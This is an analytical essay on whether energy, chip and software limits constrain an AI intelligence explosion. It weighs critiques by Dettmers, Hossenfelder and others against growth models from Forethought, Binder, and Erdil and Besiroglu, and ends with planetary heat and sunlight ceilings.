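The argument therefore depends on the claims about chips and software. Dettmers is partly right about chips, since number formats can't keep getting shorter and memory speed has fallen behind arithmetic speed. He points out that a chip can work only on data that has reached it, and that larger memories are slower because the data has farther to travel. But his claim that chips have peaked is about performance per dollar. Performance per joule is still rising, and the central estimate is that conventional chips have about seven doublings left.

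He also argues that the human brain has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough food to support a larger fetal brain. This limit on the human body's energy supply doesn't apply to machines.

### Replies to Dettmers

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied that developers use existing chips inefficiently. According to a summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, and running finished models often achieves less than 10%. Fu also argued that today's models don't yet reflect what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older hardware.

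This is a good answer to the claim that progress is about to stop, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve. Going from 20% to full use would bring a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, and going from 5% would bring a twentyfold gain, or 4.3 doublings. No further improvement could then come from this source. The energy savings would also be smaller, since a chip waiting for data draws less power than a busy one. The two appeared together in January 2026 on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. According to the episode notes, they agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful and widely adopted it is.

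The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects larger gains. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing models, low-level software and chips together can turn a series of twofold improvements into a hundredfold one. A hundredfold improvement is between six and seven doublings.

Google's data provide more direct evidence against the claim that running models efficiently is a solved problem. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year, about five doublings, and they credit software efficiency. Google's methods include processing many prompts at once to keep the chips busy, and having a small model draft text for a large one to check. The figure doesn't show how much the prompts or the quality of the answers changed, and Google can't repeat all of these gains. But Dettmers gives no measurement showing that such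 gains are nearly over.

Two readers of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* raised the possibility of different hardware. One complained that the essay ignores analog computing, including memristors (components that can store data and compute with it in the same place). The other pointed out that the brain runs on a few tens of watts, while leading AI systems use megawatts. The brain shows that ordinary digital chips are not the only possibility, but neither comment shows that engineers can build an alternative.

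### Did scaling run out in 2026?

Dettmers published the essay on December 10, 2025, so "one or two more years" of scaling would end between December 2026 and December 2027. It is too early to reject the longer deadline. He also suggested that Google's then-latest Gemini model might signal a plateau after which AI would show no meaningful improvement, but no such plateau followed.

OpenAI's pretraining loss, the measure most closely related to scaling, fell faster in 2026 than before, and task lengths kept growing quickly. Even if the fall in loss was partly a one-time catch-up, it shows that scaling still brought gains.

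Progress also didn't depend entirely on larger training runs, since some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. Dettmers had allowed for this when he warned that small companies might build the best model through better research, which would make expensive hardware a liability. That warning is hard to reconcile with his claim that software has little room left to improve.

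### Whose curve has better support?

The Erasi equation contradicts the other two critiques, which could both be right. If an AI system gets ten times the power with the same chips and software, its capability rises tenfold in the Erasi equation, by a few points in hippke's example and by a fixed amount on Dettmers's view.

They do share one assumption, that useful work per joule will stop rising before it makes an explosion possible. This denies reading (b), which a software intelligence explosion needs, and it is the claim for which all three offer the least evidence. Hippke expects algorithms to reach a limit but doesn't estimate where. Stiefel and Coggan dismiss clever algorithms by definition. Dettmers calls the Transformer nearly optimal without calculating how far it is from the optimum. The Erasi equation even counts against the conclusion it is used to support, because if brains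 really were trillions of times more efficient than computers, computers would have enormous room to improve.

Hippke's mock curve is about as well supported as the early proponents' claims. Good offered a guess about returns, and Chalmers offered a single comparison between Turing and an average person. Dettmers has a stronger case on hardware than any of them, because he identifies a physical mechanism that engineers can measure.

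On software, recent growth models have better support than the critiques. Forethought bases its estimate of r on measured progress, and its range includes values on both sides of 1, so the data could have supported the critics and still might. None of the three critiques offers a comparable estimate. The critics are right that proponents need to defend the assumption of proportional returns to power, and that most never did, but the critics' curves don't show that an explosion on fixed hardware would fail. To show that, they would need evidence that r is below 1 or that software is already close to its ceiling.

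## How fast could the energy supply itself grow?

If software and chips stopped improving, effective compute could grow only as fast as the power supply. A scenario that continues past that point relies on reading (c), and its speed depends on how quickly people or machines can build power stations, grids and factories.

### The build-out so far

The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.2 terawatts. According to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, the International Energy Agency expects use to grow by 3.6% a year until 2030. At that rate, use would double in about 20 years.

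Data centers take just under 2% of this electricity, but their use is growing much faster. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that this use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. That is about 15% a year, and AI facilities account for roughly three-quarters of the increase. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that data centers should drive about half of the growth in US power demand this decade.

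Sites built specifically for AI are growing faster still. The combined capacity of the 93 sites the IEA tracks rose tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, doubling about every seven months. Once construction ends, the total would reach roughly 50 gigawatts, and the average site would have about 540 megawatts, up from about 180 now. If one developer could train a model on all 93 sites at once, a run of 10^26 operations would take under two hours at the example cluster's efficiency. Real training runs draw far less power, because no developer controls all the sites.

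The IEA doesn't expect this pace to last. Planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than local grids can support, and the agency says companies will not build all of them. It also expects shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to persist for years. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026). That queue includes power plants and batteries as well as data centers, so it doesn't measure a shortage of electricity. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term, which suggests that much of the delay comes from how grids are managed.

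### Hossenfelder's reply to Aschenbrenner

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder responded in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024). She agreed that AI would soon outsmart people and would then improve its own algorithms. But she didn't expect an explosion, because she thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated the limits set by energy and data.

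According to Hossenfelder, Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of about a trillion dollars. He called the larger cluster "surprisingly doable", since about 1,200 new gas wells could fuel it. Hossenfelder replied that a typical power plant delivers about one gigawatt, and that fuel is not the main difficulty, because making more of an advanced product requires making more of all its components, and people have to draw up plans, approve them and move materials. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider.

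Her doubts about the dates look justified. A 100-gigawatt cluster running constantly would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 90% of what the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. Even once completed, the 93 sites it tracks would together supply only half the necessary power. Aschenbrenner's forecast looks more accurate if recent growth continues. If the largest single site draws one gigawatt at the end of 2026, and the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, as it has since mid-2024, it will reach 10 gigawatts in autumn 2029 and 100 gigawatts in mid-2032, a year or two later than he predicted.

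Missing those dates would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Hossenfelder accepted that AI could improve its own algorithms, and a software intelligence explosion needs no new power plants. Her point that a computer can't learn from information nobody has collected is more relevant to that scenario, but it is not about energy.

Aschenbrenner proposed solving physical shortages with robots that build factories, which then build more robots. Hossenfelder asked what the factories would be made of, and who would mine and transport the materials. If the answer was more robots, she thought the plan was circular. Any economy that makes its own machinery is circular in this way, and economists have a way to calculate how fast such an economy can grow.

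### Machines that build machines

Forethought uses the term "full-stack intelligence explosion" for a loop in which AI improves software, designs better chips and manufactures them. In an "industrial explosion", AI and robots expand the whole physical economy. Robots build mines, power plants and chip factories, the new chips run more AI systems, and those systems control more robots.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated the speed of this loop in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A single industry with invented numbers illustrates the method. It produces $1 of goods a year with 70 cents' worth of machines and buildings. It uses 50 cents of its output as materials and electricity, and 7 cents to replace worn-out equipment. The other 43 cents can become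 new machines and buildings. If all of that is continuously reinvested, capacity doubles in about 1.1 years.

Binder did the same calculation for 398 industries. With free labor, today's production methods and current working hours, he also got a doubling time of 1.1 years. Including the cost of robots and computing raised it to 1.2 years, and making both ten times as expensive raised it to 2.1 years. Real economies grow far more slowly because extra factories are useless without workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out.

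Energy is a bigger constraint in this calculation than metals. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels of oil that remain recoverable, and that a fivefold expansion would be impossible. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the energy source, assuming factories run around the clock and ignoring construction delays.

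| Energy supply | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at current costs | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as expensive to extract | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 17 months |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries at projected 2030 costs | 18 months |

Construction delays add several months. If materials sat in unfinished buildings for an average of two years, the first row would rise from 11 months to 17. Fast growth would also change which power plants are worth building. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, suggests that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. When capital doubles every year or so, a power station that lasts ten years is worth almost as much as one that lasts forty.

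These are maximum rates for an economy that, unlike today's, already consists mostly of heavy industry. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the first doubling of total output would take about five years if 13% of GDP went into the automated sector, and about twelve if only 0.1% did. Cutting the initial investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years, because a sector that doubles roughly every year grows about 130-fold in seven doublings.

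Electricity would grow relatively slowly at first because power plants need so much capital. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects generation to double in about four years and again in another two, when the world would be using almost 13 terawatts. These doublings require growth of 19% a year and then 41%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year during its industrialization and reached about 15% in its best years. The first doubling is therefore only a little faster than what people have achieved, but the second is much faster.

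The weakest assumption is full automation. Binder's figures start from the day when AI can do all the work an industrial economy needs, and he says current systems are not close to that. He argues that regulation would slow the process without stopping it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than its neighbors. He may be right about the eventual outcome, but his argument doesn't show when it would happen. Hossenfelder's estimate that the robot revolution will take "decades at best" could still be correct if the robots take that long to arrive.

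### What if energy falls behind?

The economy in Binder's model grows exponentially because he holds technology fixed. If automated research also improved production methods, each doubling could take less time than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how far an input such as energy could fall behind before it prevented this acceleration.

Suppose that doubling every input that can be expanded, including robots and AI workers, multiplies output by 2^d. If all inputs can expand together, d is 1 and output doubles. If energy or land can't expand as fast as the other inputs, d is lower. Using an estimate of returns to research for the whole US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth is still hyperbolic if d is above 0.68, which means that doubling the expandable inputs has to raise output by at least 60%.

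This leaves a lot of room for the energy supply to grow slowly, but much less for it to stop growing. Extra factories can't replace the power that extra AI workers need, so if neither energy use nor efficiency can increase, d eventually falls towards zero. Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that energy, land or capital would block growth of 30% a year, but didn't think the evidence could rule it out.

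### How much energy is there?

All the sunlight reaching Earth amounts to about 174,000 terawatts. Take 3.5 terawatts as a round figure for average world electricity use, about what the IEA's forecast implies for 2027. The time it takes to grow from one to the other is:

years = ln(174,000 / 3.5) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

That gives about 370 years at 3% a year and just under 80 at 15%. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, make the same comparison but start from total energy use, about 20 terawatts, so growth reaches the limit sooner, after about 300 years at 3% or 60 at 15%. In both versions, the starting point matters much less than the growth rate. Doubling the initial energy supply would shorten the time by only about 23 years at 3%, or five at 15%.

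The 15% is the recent growth rate of data-center electricity use, all of which Nachtrieb and Smith count as AI. The world's total electricity use is still growing more slowly. If 2% of demand grows by 15% a year and the rest by 3%, the total grows by 3.2%. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, and the total would grow at close to 15% a year only after that. An industrial explosion would be faster than either of their cases, so the table includes yearly doubling.

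| Limit | Power in terawatts | Years at 3% | Years at 15% | Years if power doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New heat warms Earth by 1°C | about 1,700 | 210 | 44 | 9 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 370 | 77 | 16 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1,100 | 230 | 47 |

The first row deals with waste heat. Nearly all the energy that computers and factories use ends up as heat. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so warming the surface by 1°C, or 0.35%, takes about 1.4% more heat. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the extra heat needed is about 1,700 terawatts. This ignores feedbacks such as melting ice, which would lower the limit.

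Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that Earth's capacity to shed heat will become the main bottleneck for AI within decades. They distinguish fossil and nuclear energy, which add new heat, from solar and wind power, which mostly redirect heat that Earth would have absorbed anyway. The distinction is sound, though dark solar panels on pale desert sand absorb some extra sunlight. But Zhu and Zhu don't quantify the limit, and current waste heat is far below it. The 93 AI sites release about one seven-millionth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. Waste heat becomes urgent within decades only if total power use grows by about 15% a year or more and most of that power doesn't come from ground-based solar. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would cause serious damage much sooner.

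New technology wouldn't remove the heat limit on Earth. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, notes that the limit also applies to nuclear fusion and to solar power beamed down from space. He expects superintelligence to loosen resource limits at first, but thinks faster growth could soon use up the gains. Moving the computers into space would avoid heating Earth, but Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum is a good insulator, so large orbiting data centers would need radiators covering several square kilometers.

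Even expansion to other stars couldn't sustain exponential growth. If energy use grew by 15% a year and stars were evenly spread, the occupied region would have to expand faster than light once its radius passed 20 light-years. From then on, the energy supply could grow no faster than the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential.

### Large but finite

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that Earth could support about 10^17 simulated workers, more than ten million for every person alive. They assume that 10^40 operations a year are physically feasible on Earth and that each worker needs 10^23 of them, a figure based on an estimate of how much the human brain computes.

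The estimate depends on much better hardware. Even with all the sunlight reaching Earth and no losses in collecting it, computers would have to perform about 1.8 × 10^15 operations per joule. That is six times the central estimate for the best possible conventional chips at 16-bit precision, though far below the Landauer limit. With Nvidia's B200 chips, the same energy would run about 10^14 workers. One percent of the sunlight would run a trillion, more than a hundred for each living person. Uncertainty about the brain could change all these numbers a hundredfold, but the workforce would still be enormous.

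A distant limit therefore permits a very large explosion, though not an infinite one. All AI data centers had a combined 30 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which could grow almost six million-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. Capability would rise about 2,400-fold under the square-root rule, but by only 34 points if each tenfold increase in power adds five points. Under the 2022 scaling law, training on that much power would remove about 90% of the reducible loss if efficiency and run length stayed fixed.

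The limit is also a poor guide to speed. Jones's equation better describes what happens when the power supply grows slowly. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, progress slows unless power grows at least a third as fast as software efficiency. If power grows at a steady rate, software efficiency therefore ends up growing three times as fast. Each time power doubles, software efficiency then doubles three times, so effective compute increases by a factor of 16.

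Once progress has settled to that pace, another thousandfold rise in effective compute requires two and a half doublings of power. That takes about 49 years at the IEA's growth rate of 3.6% a year, about 12 years at 15%, and two and a half years if power doubles every year. Few people would call a thousandfold rise over half a century an explosion, but slower power growth only delays the rise, as long as software still has room to improve.
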